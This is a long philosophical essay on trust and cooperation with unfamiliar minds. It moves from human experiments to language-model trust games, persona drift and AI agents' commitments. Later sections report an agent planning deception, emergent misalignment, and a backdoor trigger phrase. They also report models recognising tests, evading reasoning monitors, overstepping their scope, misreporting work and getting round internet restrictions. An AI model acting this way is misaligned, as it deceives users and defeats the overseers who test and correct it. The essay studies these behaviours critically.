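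Norms are a poor guide to someone who understands them but won't follow them. A swindler knows what his victims expect and can predict them well, while they predict him badly. They would do better to stop relying on the norms and work out what he wants, which is the method Dennett describes. The two accounts are compatible, and people seem to use both. Shaping can also go in both directions, since the shopkeeper could learn some of the convent's rules and stop offering the nun gifts she will only give away.

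### Minds too strange to assess

Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, considers minds far stranger than these. He argues that technology could produce descendants of present-day humans who are no longer human, possibly including artificial intelligences. These "posthumans" might be too clever for us to follow their thoughts. Their experiences might be so different from ours that we couldn't imagine their lives or judge whether those lives were worth living.

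This leads to what Roden calls the "posthuman impasse". The stakes are very high, so we ought to assess posthumans before our technology produces them. But if they are different enough from us, we can't assess them beforehand, and ignoring them would be irresponsible. Roden responds by accepting that we could learn what posthumans are like only by witnessing their emergence, and he infers that we have an interest in making or becoming them. This is risky, because if the results were terrible, we would find out too late to prevent them.

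In Roden's most radical example, people share their thoughts directly through a rich kind of thinking that doesn't use language, until they no longer need language. They might then no longer have beliefs and desires of the kind that sentences can express. Davidson's view supports this, because he held that believing something requires understanding that one might be mistaken, which in turn requires a shared language. Dennett would probably answer that if we could predict these beings by treating them as having beliefs, they would have beliefs in the only sense that matters. If we couldn't, we couldn't interpret them, and any norm that we had to explain to them in words would fail too.

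Roden's argument mostly concerns whether we could judge how good or bad posthuman lives would be, but a bargain requires less understanding than that. Herodotus tells a story about Carthaginian traders on the coast of Africa who laid out their goods on a beach, went back to their ships and raised smoke. The local people came down, left gold beside the goods and withdrew. If the traders thought the gold was enough, they took it and sailed away. Otherwise they returned to their ships and waited for the local people to add more. According to Herodotus, neither side cheated.

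Whether or not this ever happened, it shows how little two sides need to understand about each other to make a simple exchange. Each side has to find out what the other will accept, recognise when the other has done its part, and have some reason to expect that it will. Neither has to know what the other's life is like. People also make contracts with companies, which as far as anyone knows have no experiences, although human beings run them and can explain what they want.

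The more open-ended an agreement is, the better the parties need to understand each other. If you ask a neighbour to keep your garden tidy while you are away, you don't have to tell her not to pave it over, because she knows what people want from gardens. You might have to tell a mind very unlike yours this, along with many other things you wouldn't think to mention. So a posthuman might be a suitable partner for trading metals but not for looking after a child.

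It also helped the traders that both sides could walk away and that both presumably hoped to trade again. The repeated-game condition for cooperation is about what each player gains and loses, not how alike the players are. A mind that could take the gold and never needed to trade again would have no incentive to leave the goods. Speed could also be a problem. Roden discusses a novel by Charles Stross in which software agents trade too fast for humans to follow. People might know what such agents wanted and still be unable to check whether they were keeping an agreement.

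A cautious person could start with small bargains. Suppose you know nothing about a steady mind, so you treat every possible rate of keeping its word, from never to always, as equally likely. After it has kept all of the first n bargains, the chance that it will keep the next one is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

To pass the 90% threshold for cases where you stand to lose nine times as much from a betrayal as you could gain, the mind must keep nine bargains in a row. But the formula assumes that the tenth bargain is the same kind of situation as the first nine. With human partners, we know roughly which differences matter, such as that a larger sum might tempt them but a different colour of paper won't. We might not know this about a very strange mind, and one that kept nine small bargains only to cheat in the tenth would have the same record as an honest one.

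### Understanding between autistic and non-autistic people

Differences between people can affect how well they understand one another, and we can study these even though no one has yet bargained with a posthuman. Psychologists long attributed autistic people's social difficulties to supposed deficits in autistic people. In 2012, Damian Milton argued that non-autistic people also fail to understand autistic people, and he called this mutual failure the "double empathy problem". *The social self* includes a description of it as "a breakdown in mutual understanding (that can happen between any two people)", which is more likely when their dispositions are very different.

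If Milton is right, autistic people should communicate well with each other. *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 72 adults in nine chains of eight. Three chains were autistic, three were non-autistic, and three alternated, starting with a non-autistic person. A researcher told the first person in each chain a story with 30 details about a bear's surreal adventure. That person retold it to the second, and so on down the chain. Everyone knew which kind of chain they were in.

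On average, people passed on 13.0 details in the autistic chains and 12.4 in the non-autistic chains, but only 8.9 in the mixed chains. People in mixed chains also tended to report less rapport with their neighbours. This looks like strong support for Milton, since autistic participants talking to each other did as well as non-autistic participants talking to each other.

Crompton and colleagues report that the mixed chains lost details faster, but their regression implies the opposite, with the non-autistic chains losing about 2.2 details per retelling and the mixed chains about 1.6. The mixed chains did worse mainly because the first person passed on about 14 details instead of 20. That person was always non-autistic and speaking to an autistic listener. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these speakers may have been anxious or may have simplified the story to be helpful, but there were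 only three of them, so they may just have had poor memories. The mixed chains also kept a smaller share of what the first person had passed on (52% on average, compared with 59% and 64% in the other chains), which suggests that the poor start wasn't the whole explanation. The analysis also treated the 72 participants as independent, although nobody could pass on a detail that had already dropped out of the story.

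A much larger study, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025), has since found no such effect. It tested 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in chains of six that each passed on a fictional story and a factual passage. The researchers published their methods in advance, along with their prediction that the mixed chains would do worse again. They found no significant difference between the three kinds of chain for either text. For the fictional story, the results were about eight times as likely if the kind of chain made no difference as if it did, and for the factual passage they were 125 times as likely. The autistic chains did lose the fictional story slightly faster than the non-autistic ones, but the researchers had not predicted this difference and it only just reached significance.

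People in the non-autistic chains gave the highest rapport ratings. On a 500-point scale, people retelling a text rated rapport about 36 points lower in mixed chains and about 33 points lower in autistic chains. Listeners who knew whether the speaker was autistic rated their rapport about 20 points higher than listeners who didn't.

The larger study deserves more weight because it had more chains and its analysis accounted for links between people in the same chain. The researchers think the two results may differ because the new participants varied more in age, gender, ethnicity and IQ, which could have hidden the effect of being autistic or not. They also suggest that the younger autistic participants may have worked harder to appear non-autistic. If so, mixed chains did well partly because one side adapted to the other, as McGeer and Zawidzki would expect. The researchers warn that such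 effort can harm mental health over time.

Retelling a story also doesn't require anyone to predict what another person will feel or do. In *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024), people from the general population watched videos of others describing emotional events and found it significantly harder to follow the emotions of autistic narrators. The 2025 chain study cites experiments in which autistic and non-autistic observers each predicted the movements of their own group better. So Milton may well be right about reading feelings and movements, even if information passes between the two groups without much loss. An autistic and a non-autistic person might find each other hard to read and still arrange a loan without difficulty. They would have a shared language and ordinary human needs to help them, which a person and a posthuman might not.

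### Players of different ability

Cooperation also depends on whether players can follow a plan and expect others to follow one. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) reports experiments on this with 792 people. Participants first took a reasoning test and a personality questionnaire. In some sessions, the researchers then separated people with high reasoning scores from people with low scores, without telling them why. Participants played many repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. Two cooperators got 48 points each, and two defectors got 25 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12.

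When each game had a 75% chance of continuing after every round, the two groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%. When the chance of continuing was only 50%, both groups mostly cooperated little, apart from one unusual session, so the high scorers weren't simply more generous.

In theory, even the shorter games gave players enough reason to cooperate if they expected their partners to do the same. Suppose a player can either always defect or cooperate until her partner defects. In the longer games, the cooperative strategy pays better if she thinks there is more than a 16% chance that her partner is also using it. In the shorter games, the players have less future together, so she needs to think that chance is more than 38%.

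The groups differed mainly in that low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated. This gained them two points immediately but tended to lose them more later. Proto and colleagues think the low scorers lost track of their own strategy when a quick gain was available. In games without that temptation, both groups kept to an arrangement equally well once they had found one.

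Personality mattered less than one might expect. People who scored high on agreeableness, a trait that includes altruism and trust, cooperated about 10% more at first, but the difference was small by the end. Groups of highly conscientious people cooperated less, apparently because conscientiousness includes caution, and cautious players don't like to risk being the only one to cooperate. This suggests that a kind partner who can't keep to a plan may be harder to cooperate with than a less kind one who can. But the players were university students playing for small sums, and conscientiousness had only a weak effect when the researchers didn't group people by it.

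In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos later had 214 people in Heidelberg play the same game, either in groups with similar ability scores or in mixed groups. Overall, the mixed groups cooperated more and earned more. Over the first 20 games, groups of low scorers cooperated about 22% less than the mixed groups, and groups of high scorers about 10% more. Low scorers learned to cooperate faster in mixed groups, while high scorers did somewhat worse there.

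In mixed groups, the high scorers also became less likely to cooperate again after a round in which only their partner had defected. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which harsher strategies do better when partners make more mistakes. This could matter a good deal between very different minds, because each might fail to recognise the other's mistakes as mistakes. If a partner misunderstands the date and fails to deliver, and you punish it for cheating, it may see your punishment as an unprovoked attack.

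None of these players knew how their partners had scored. When Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) disclosed the scores in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cooperation fell because more intelligent players had less trust in partners of lower ability. In the 2025 chain study, however, learning about a diagnosis was associated with better rapport. Whether knowing about a difference helps seems to depend on what people already believe about it.

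### Trust games between language models

Language models also form expectations about others, and much of what they learn about people comes from written descriptions. In *Social Priors* (October 2026), Kumar, Eilender and Anderson tested how such descriptions affect a model's behaviour. They trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on matched sets of more than 12,000 invented documents, such as news articles and policy briefs, about how people use AI assistants. The sets described the same tasks but gave users different motives. In the "prosocial" set, most users wanted to help others, and in the "antisocial" set, most wanted to exploit them.

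In a trust game, each trained model then decided how much of 10 dollars to send to another player, who received three times the amount sent. The researchers varied the description of the other player and the record of how that player had treated others. They also tried a random device that decided how much to return. The table gives the average amounts that models sent after seeing ten earlier exchanges.

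| Other player and record | Prosocial training | Antisocial training |
|---|---|---|
| AI user who had returned money generously | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Person who had returned money generously | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| Person who had exploited others | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device with the same exploitative record | $5.40 | $7.20 |

The models with antisocial training showed the least trust in the people their training documents described. They gave even an AI user with an excellent record only half as much as they gave another person with the same record. The more intelligent players in Lambrecht and colleagues' study likewise changed their behaviour when they learned something about the kind of partner they had.

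A separate simulation shows how much one suspicious or exploitative participant can damage cooperation. Groups of five agents shared a resource that would run out if they took too much. When one of the five had antisocial training, all 15 groups exhausted the resource within twelve months, although the other four would otherwise have managed it sustainably. With a prosocial agent in its place, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full period. In every run with an antisocial agent, that agent privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. It understood them well enough to plan to deceive them, so the groups didn't fail because the agents' minds were too different to communicate.

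The amounts in the trust game are hard to interpret as degrees of trust. Models with either kind of training predicted that the generous AI user would return about 15 dollars if they sent all 10. Going by that prediction alone, they should have sent all 10 dollars, yet the models with antisocial training sent less than four. Some of the money may also have been a gift, because models with prosocial training gave more to AI users on average even when they could get nothing back. The models with prosocial training also sent more to an exploitative partner when they had more evidence against it. After seeing only three exploitative exchanges, both kinds of model sent nothing. Not all the results held for a second model, OLMo, which also sent more after prosocial training but expected slightly less in return.

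Asking models whether they trust each other doesn't solve the problem. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) paired each of three now-old models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, with a copy of itself. They measured trust with a questionnaire designed for human couples, an investment game, and a test of how easily one copy could persuade the other to change its answer. Before some of the tests, the two copies had a friendly conversation. The questionnaire scores had either little correlation or a strong negative correlation with the other measures. Friendly conversation made the models easier to persuade even when the arguments stayed the same, which looks more like gullibility than well-founded trust. Since no model was paired with a different one, the experiment can't show how unlike models would get on.

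The gap between the person and the random device is the most interesting result for telling trust from reliance. Someone who merely relied on the return would have no reason to treat a person and a device with the same record so differently, but someone who could feel betrayed might well avoid the person and take the same risk with the device. However, the models with antisocial training had read thousands of documents in which people exploit others and none in which random devices do, so they may have learned to send less whenever the other player was human, without thinking that anyone owed them anything.

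Human players' transfers are ambiguous too. A person may send money because she is generous, enjoys a gamble or wants the experimenter to think well of her. Seeing how she reacts to a disappointment would help show whether she trusted the receiver. If he returns nothing because his bank has frozen his account, someone who trusted him will probably excuse him, but if he kept the money, she will want an explanation or an apology. A language model could produce a convincing complaint in the second case just by imitating complaints that people have written.

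## How stable is the character of AI systems, and does stability make them trustworthy?

A language model can imitate a complaint because it has learned to continue almost any kind of text. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing by all sorts of people, including doctors, swindlers and novelists. This model can write as any of these people or their characters, but it has no settled character of its own. Developers then train it further on examples of how a helpful assistant answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it usually writes as that assistant. Whoever deploys the model can also add instructions, such as to be brief or to act as a tutor. A model's persona is the character it displays in a conversation as a result of its training and any added instructions.

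A persona can drift as a conversation grows longer. A developer can change it by training the model further, sometimes without meaning to. The developer can also replace one version with another under the same name. Users often get no warning of these changes.

### Finding the default persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) investigated how firmly training ties a model to its assistant persona in *The Assistant Axis*. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a many-dimensional space, so the researchers could examine where a model's activations lie when it acts as the assistant.

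The researchers had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each role, they combined five sets of instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. They kept the answers that another model judged to be in character and averaged the activations to get a position for the role. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself.

Next, Lu and colleagues looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and professional roles such as reviewer and consultant were at the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional end. It was in the middle on the other main directions, which suggests that the first direction measures how much a persona resembles the assistant. They then defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role-played character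 to the default assistant.

To test whether the axis influences behaviour, they changed the activations while the models were writing. Without interference, Qwen said Alibaba had developed it even when told to act as an economist. When the researchers pushed it away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Strong pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing the models towards the assistant made them less likely to give harmful answers when users told them to play a villain.

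The axis also affected models that had only been pretrained. Pushing these models towards the assistant end made them write more like therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The assistant therefore seems to be partly a blend of human characters that the model learned about in pretraining.

### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues then had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the default persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or wanted to discuss whether the AI was self-aware. This happened in all three models, whichever system played the user.

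A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the latest message, whose content accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This looks more like a response to the situation than a gradual change of character. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker in illegal share tips when the user told it to. A few ordinary practical questions then brought it back towards the assistant, after which it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns. This resembles the situationist claim that small changes in circumstances decide whether someone behaves well.

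Moving away from the default is not always harmful. The roles "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing a demon gave more harmful answers. Still, models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, and those further away did so more often. In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was concerned. Qwen assured them they weren't losing touch with reality. In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user who was hinting at suicide.

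The researchers tried to prevent this with a method they call activation capping. If *h* is the model's activation, *v* is the Assistant Axis (scaled to length one) and τ is a chosen minimum, the method replaces *h* with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activation lies along the axis. Suppose τ is 5. If the activation is at 7, nothing happens. If it is at 3, the method adds 2 to bring it up to 5. The model can therefore move freely as long as it doesn't go too far from the assistant.

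Capping reduced harmful answers to villain-style prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion, and Llama recognised the user's distress. But none of the three models was among the most advanced, and the users were simulated. The replays also reused the original user messages, although a real person who received better answers would probably have replied differently.

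### Long coding sessions

The finding that coding keeps models close to their default persona seems to conflict with *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studied much longer coding sessions. The researchers tested 23 models from ten organisations using a real session in which a programmer and an AI agent exchanged 1,242 turns and the agent took 9,643 steps. At 12 points they copied the session so far, gave the copy to a model and asked it an unrelated question about itself, such as its favourite programming language. They discarded the copy afterwards so that one question couldn't affect the next. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

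Another model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). After filler, a model might say it had no preferences, while after the real coding session it might choose Python and praise it. On five questions related to coding, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the coding session than after filler. The effect was already present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Coding tools often summarise a session when it gets too long, but this didn't reliably restore the original persona.

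The two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues tracked a model's activations while it helped with code, while Ding and colleagues asked it personal questions after a long stretch of work. A model could stay close to the assistant character while fixing a bug and still answer personal questions more freely afterwards. Ding and colleagues also say they measured a model's manner, and that steering along one internal direction didn't reproduce their scores.

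This kind of drift is also mostly a change in personality and not in character, since a programmer has little reason to trust an agent less because it now says it likes Python. After the coding session, four Anthropic models also more often added extra text when told to reply with only a single command. This matters more for reliance, because software that expects a bare command could fail.

All 23 models also received a session that a Claude model had helped to write, so the other companies' models may have been imitating Claude's style. When Ding and colleagues extended the work to 57 sessions, their main judge found an average drop of only 0.165 points for the model they tested most, and other judges disagreed about whether there was any drop. The differences between models were more consistent. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 hardly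 drifted.

The researchers could restore the assistant's manner by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens, or word fragments, that reminded the model it was an AI with no preferences and showed it how to answer briefly. But that reminder nearly gives away the correct answer to a question about preferences. On new tests of whether models kept to a required format, the exchange worked no better than a similar one that didn't mention the persona.

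### Returning to type and moving towards others

If a user wants a persona other than the model's default, drifting back to the default is the problem. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, told three models to be either sarcastic or cold. They ran each model through 100 conversations of 100 turns, with the user's lines written in advance. Another model scored all 90,000 replies, including those given without special instructions. For each reply, the scoring model's prompt included three similar examples that people had rated. The table shows how far each instructed style was from the model's own default on a seven-point scale.

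| Model and style | Early in the conversation | Late in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, sarcastic | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini, sarcastic | 2.84 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, sarcastic | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3, cold | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, cold | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cold | 2.97 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek and GPT lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. All three became warmer after being told to be cold. So a default persona can weaken when a user is distressed and still return despite an instruction.

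Gemini kept to its assigned style best, but that steadiness wasn't always desirable. In a separate test, Reani and colleagues told each model to behave in a deliberately unethical and psychologically harmful way. Gemini complied every time. GPT refused or overrode the instruction in all 100 trials, and DeepSeek's service returned blocks or errors in all 100.

Models also influence each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies tended to be similar to each other in wording and content, and distinct from those of other models. When two different models debated, their last replies were on average 23.6% closer in wording and content than when each debated itself.

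Part of this convergence may occur because speakers in the same conversation talk about the same things. That explains less well why some models moved much more than others. On a scale where 0 means a model ended up where it does when debating itself and 1 means it ended up where its partner does when debating itself, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Models paired with Claude Haiku also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does.

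Ko and Geiping found that some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it as the debate went on, while Grok 4.1 kept a strong position. A debate with nothing at stake is weak evidence of how a model would negotiate, but a firm might reasonably ask whether its purchasing agent would still hold out for a low price after twenty messages from a persuasive seller. The firm would want an agent that is hard to persuade, while a user correcting an agent's mistake would want one that is easy to persuade.

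### Narrow training that changes a great deal

Further training can change a model more deeply than a conversation does. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. In about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions, it gave malicious advice, said that AI should enslave humans, or expressed similar views, while the original model did none of this.

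Training on the same flawed code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, so the code alone doesn't explain the change. The change seems to depend on what the examples imply about the character of whoever wrote them. A model trained on text about many deceitful people may fit the examples most easily by becoming more like those people in general.

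Later work supports this explanation. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported finding internal features linked to the effect, including one associated with morally questionable characters. They also reported that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect. Anthropic researchers found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became more willing to deceive and to sabotage work. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting mostly prevented these other behaviors, presumably because cheating no longer implied that the model was dishonest.

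Doris argued that one bad trait in a person is weak evidence of another. In a language model, a bad trait may be stronger evidence, at least when training produced it. If an assistant starts to hide faults in its code after an update, its users have some reason to check its medical advice too. Most answers from Betley's model were not malicious, however, and training doesn't usually consist of thousands of examples of bad conduct. Even so, a developer who changes a model for one purpose can't assume the rest of its character will stay the same.

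### What models say about themselves

People cannot reliably detect such changes by asking models what they are like. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Pengrui Han and colleagues gave models personality questionnaires and then tested behaviour such as risk-taking and flattery. Models that had been through assistant training answered more consistently, but their answers did not reliably predict their behaviour. Instructing a model to adopt a personality changed its answers much more than its behaviour.

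This fits the study by Buyl and colleagues, in which models' scores on a trust questionnaire did not match how they acted. A model has read many questionnaires and descriptions of personality, so it can give consistent answers without acting in line with them. A person who says she is punctual is usually drawing on memories of arriving on time, but a model may have nothing comparable to draw on.

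Models are sometimes right about themselves, however. Lu and colleagues mention experiments in which models trained to behave in a particular way could describe that behaviour, and others in which models predicted their own responses better than other models could. Asking a model about a specific behaviour, such as whether it tends to write insecure code, may therefore be more useful than asking whether it is conscientious. Even so, someone deciding how far to rely on a model should give more weight to its record in similar work than to how it describes itself.

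### When a familiar persona disappears

Millions of people have used AI systems long enough to get used to a particular persona. Replika is an app that offers AI companions, and many users treated theirs as a romantic partner. In February 2023, the company removed the companions' ability to take part in erotic role-play. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the reaction in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* and found that many users felt their companion was no longer the same. Those users were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version.

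People reacted similarly, though often for different reasons, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had built their work around the older model, and others missed its warmth. OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days but removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

These reactions show how much people can care about a stable persona, but they don't all show broken trust. Someone whose working instructions stop producing good results has lost something she relied on. A user who feels betrayed may be blaming the company, which invited people to form attachments and then changed the product without asking them. This user's case partly resembles that of Bennett's Andrea, whose friend Ben changed and disappointed her trust without wronging her. But Ben changed by himself, whereas a company decided to change the companion.

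People's affection for a persona does not show that it deserves their trust. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. A model that had always flattered its users like this would have been stable, and many of them might have missed it after it was withdrawn, but it would still have harmed them whenever they asked about a bad plan and it told them the plan was good.

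### Character or rules?

A developer can try to make a model dependable by giving it rules, by cultivating its character, or by combining the two. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic argued for relying mainly on character. The company grants that rules are clear in advance, that people can easily see when a model breaks them, and that they make it harder to talk a model into bad behaviour. But rules can't cover every situation, and a model that follows them rigidly may do harm in cases the people who wrote them never imagined. Anthropic therefore prefers to explain its reasons and develop good values and judgement in the model, while keeping a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases.

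Anthropic also argues that narrow rules may affect the rest of a model's character. A model trained always to suggest professional help when a user mentions an emotional problem, even when this doesn't help the user, might learn that it is the kind of system that puts protecting itself ahead of helping people. The experiments on insecure code make this worry more plausible, since they suggest that models generalize from narrow examples to broad character traits. But they don't show that such a rule would have a similar effect.

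The obvious objection is that good judgement is much harder to check than obedience to a rule. A bank can verify that its system never transfers more than 1,000 euros without approval, but it can't so easily verify that the system is prudent. Even if the model explains its decisions, the bank still needs to know whether the explanations are accurate. A rule also gives users a definite standard to hold the developer to.

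The strategy also depends on the character lasting. Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, concluded that training ties models only loosely to their assistant persona. Values that hold during ordinary requests but weaken when a user is lonely and distressed would fail when the user most needed them. A supporter of Anthropic's approach could answer that rules have the same problem, because a model that has drifted from its persona can break rules. Limits outside the model, such as a bank's own block on large transfers, don't depend on the model's character.

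Another objection is that a stable character may reflect the company's choice rather than the user's. Reani and colleagues accept that companies may block harmful personas, but are less comfortable with models that become warm after a user has asked for distance. A patient who wants plain medical information may not want the machine to sound like a friend, and if it returns to a friendly persona, the company's preference overrides hers. Greater stability would make this worse unless users could choose among acceptable styles and have their choice last.

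### Steady but not trustworthy

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that had little to do with drift. Its researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision.

Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users about its work. In tests, it sometimes went beyond its task without checking with the user, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when this was unsafe. PYMNTS's *OpenAI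 Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want.

The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. Users want this because they can't rely on an agent that gives up at the first obstacle. But a persistent agent can also get around obstacles that someone put there on purpose. If it lacks permission to open a file, for example, it might look for another way in when it should stop and ask.

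PYMNTS reports that Jain described this as a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. A simple rule won't remove the trade-off, because an agent that asks permission for every step saves its user little time, while one that never asks will eventually do something the user would have forbidden. The agent needs to judge whether an obstacle is a nuisance or a limit it should respect. Anthropic wants to cultivate this sort of judgement, but OpenAI's tests suggest that it is hard to instil.

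Baier's babysitter who painted the nursery purple overstepped in a similar way. If she had also not told the parents, they would have had a second, perhaps more serious, complaint. People can often correct an agent that oversteps if it tells them what it has done, but if its reports are unreliable, they lose their main way of finding out that anything needs correcting.

A consistent version of this model would have been no more trustworthy. If it overstepped its instructions in the same situations every time, its users could learn to predict this and plan around it. They would have better grounds for relying on it in certain tasks, but it would still lack the commitment to do only what they had trusted it to do.

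### Good behaviour during tests

A disposition may also appear steady because people only observe it under certain conditions. Betley and colleagues trained another version of their model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions that contained the phrase, but seemed normal otherwise. Testers who didn't know the phrase could have asked thousands of questions and found nothing wrong.

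Something similar can happen without a planted phrase, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to extracts from its system card (a document describing the model's tests and risks) quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and showed more signs of being aware that it was being evaluated. Such awareness makes good test results less informative, though it doesn't prove that a model behaves differently outside tests.

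Tests could be misleading if an AI agent can recognise them. Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions in 5% of tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will overstep in only 0.5% of them. The developer will see about ten failures in 2,000 tests, but there will be about a hundred in 2,000 real tasks. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error and will make the developer more confident that the rate is 0.5%.

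The developer needs tests that the agent can't distinguish from real work, or a way to monitor the real work. Monitoring can catch things that tests miss. When another OpenAI model got round its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. But monitors often rely on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading that kind of monitoring in some tests, according to thezvi, citing the system card.

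## Who or what could be held to a commitment made by an artificial mind?

A monitoring system may reveal that an AI agent has broken an agreement, but someone still has to put things right. If Daniel fails to repay a loan from Maria, she knows whom to ask. The people who run an AI agent can copy it, retrain it, change its persona or erase its memory in an afternoon, and it may then be unclear whom its agreements still bind.

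Suppose a chain of bakeries can't afford to keep all its shops open, so it asks an AI agent to work out which ones are losing money. The agent agrees to deliver a report by Friday and to keep its contents confidential. A consultancy runs the agent, using a language model that it rents from a developer. On Wednesday, before the agent has finished, one of those four changes takes place.

### What the bakery was dealing with

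The consultancy is the easiest party to hold to the commitment. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to what its website's chatbot had told a customer about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The bakery might well have a similar claim against the consultancy. But the consultancy's staff may not know about the agreement, and if anything understood what the bakery wanted and agreed to do it, it was something in the computer.

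Philosophers have proposed several candidates for what we talk to when we talk to a language model. One is the model itself, the fixed set of numbers, called weights, that training produces. But the same model may be holding thousands of conversations at once. If it were the party to the agreement, it might have promised the bakery to keep the report secret and promised a rival, in another conversation, to pass on everything it learned about the bakery. A particular machine is no better a candidate, since one reply may come from a data centre in New York and the next from one in Texas, and a single processor can serve many customers at once (Beckmann and Butlin, *Where is the Mind?*, 2026).

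The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to a particular conversation and its memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares such an entity with the shopping cart on a retail website, which remains the same cart for the customer even though computers all over the world may run it.

Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because he sees little more than the transcript connecting one step of a conversation with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores internal results from earlier words and uses them to produce each new word. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature standing for "rabbit" became active before the model had written the first word of the line. That feature then steered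 the line towards its ending, much as an intention would.

If a different model takes over in the middle of a conversation, it can read the transcript but can't use those stored results, so it has to compute its own and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains one mind after another, while Chalmers allows that a single thread can run through several models. A model that took over the bakery's job would find the promise in the transcript, but not the earlier model's half-formed plan for keeping it.

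Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views that define a mind by its persona. A mind might be the processing in one conversation for as long as it displays one persona, or it might be everything a model does under that persona, wherever it runs. They are drawn to these views because a persona's values seem more consistent than those of a whole model, or of an instance that a user can talk into a new character.

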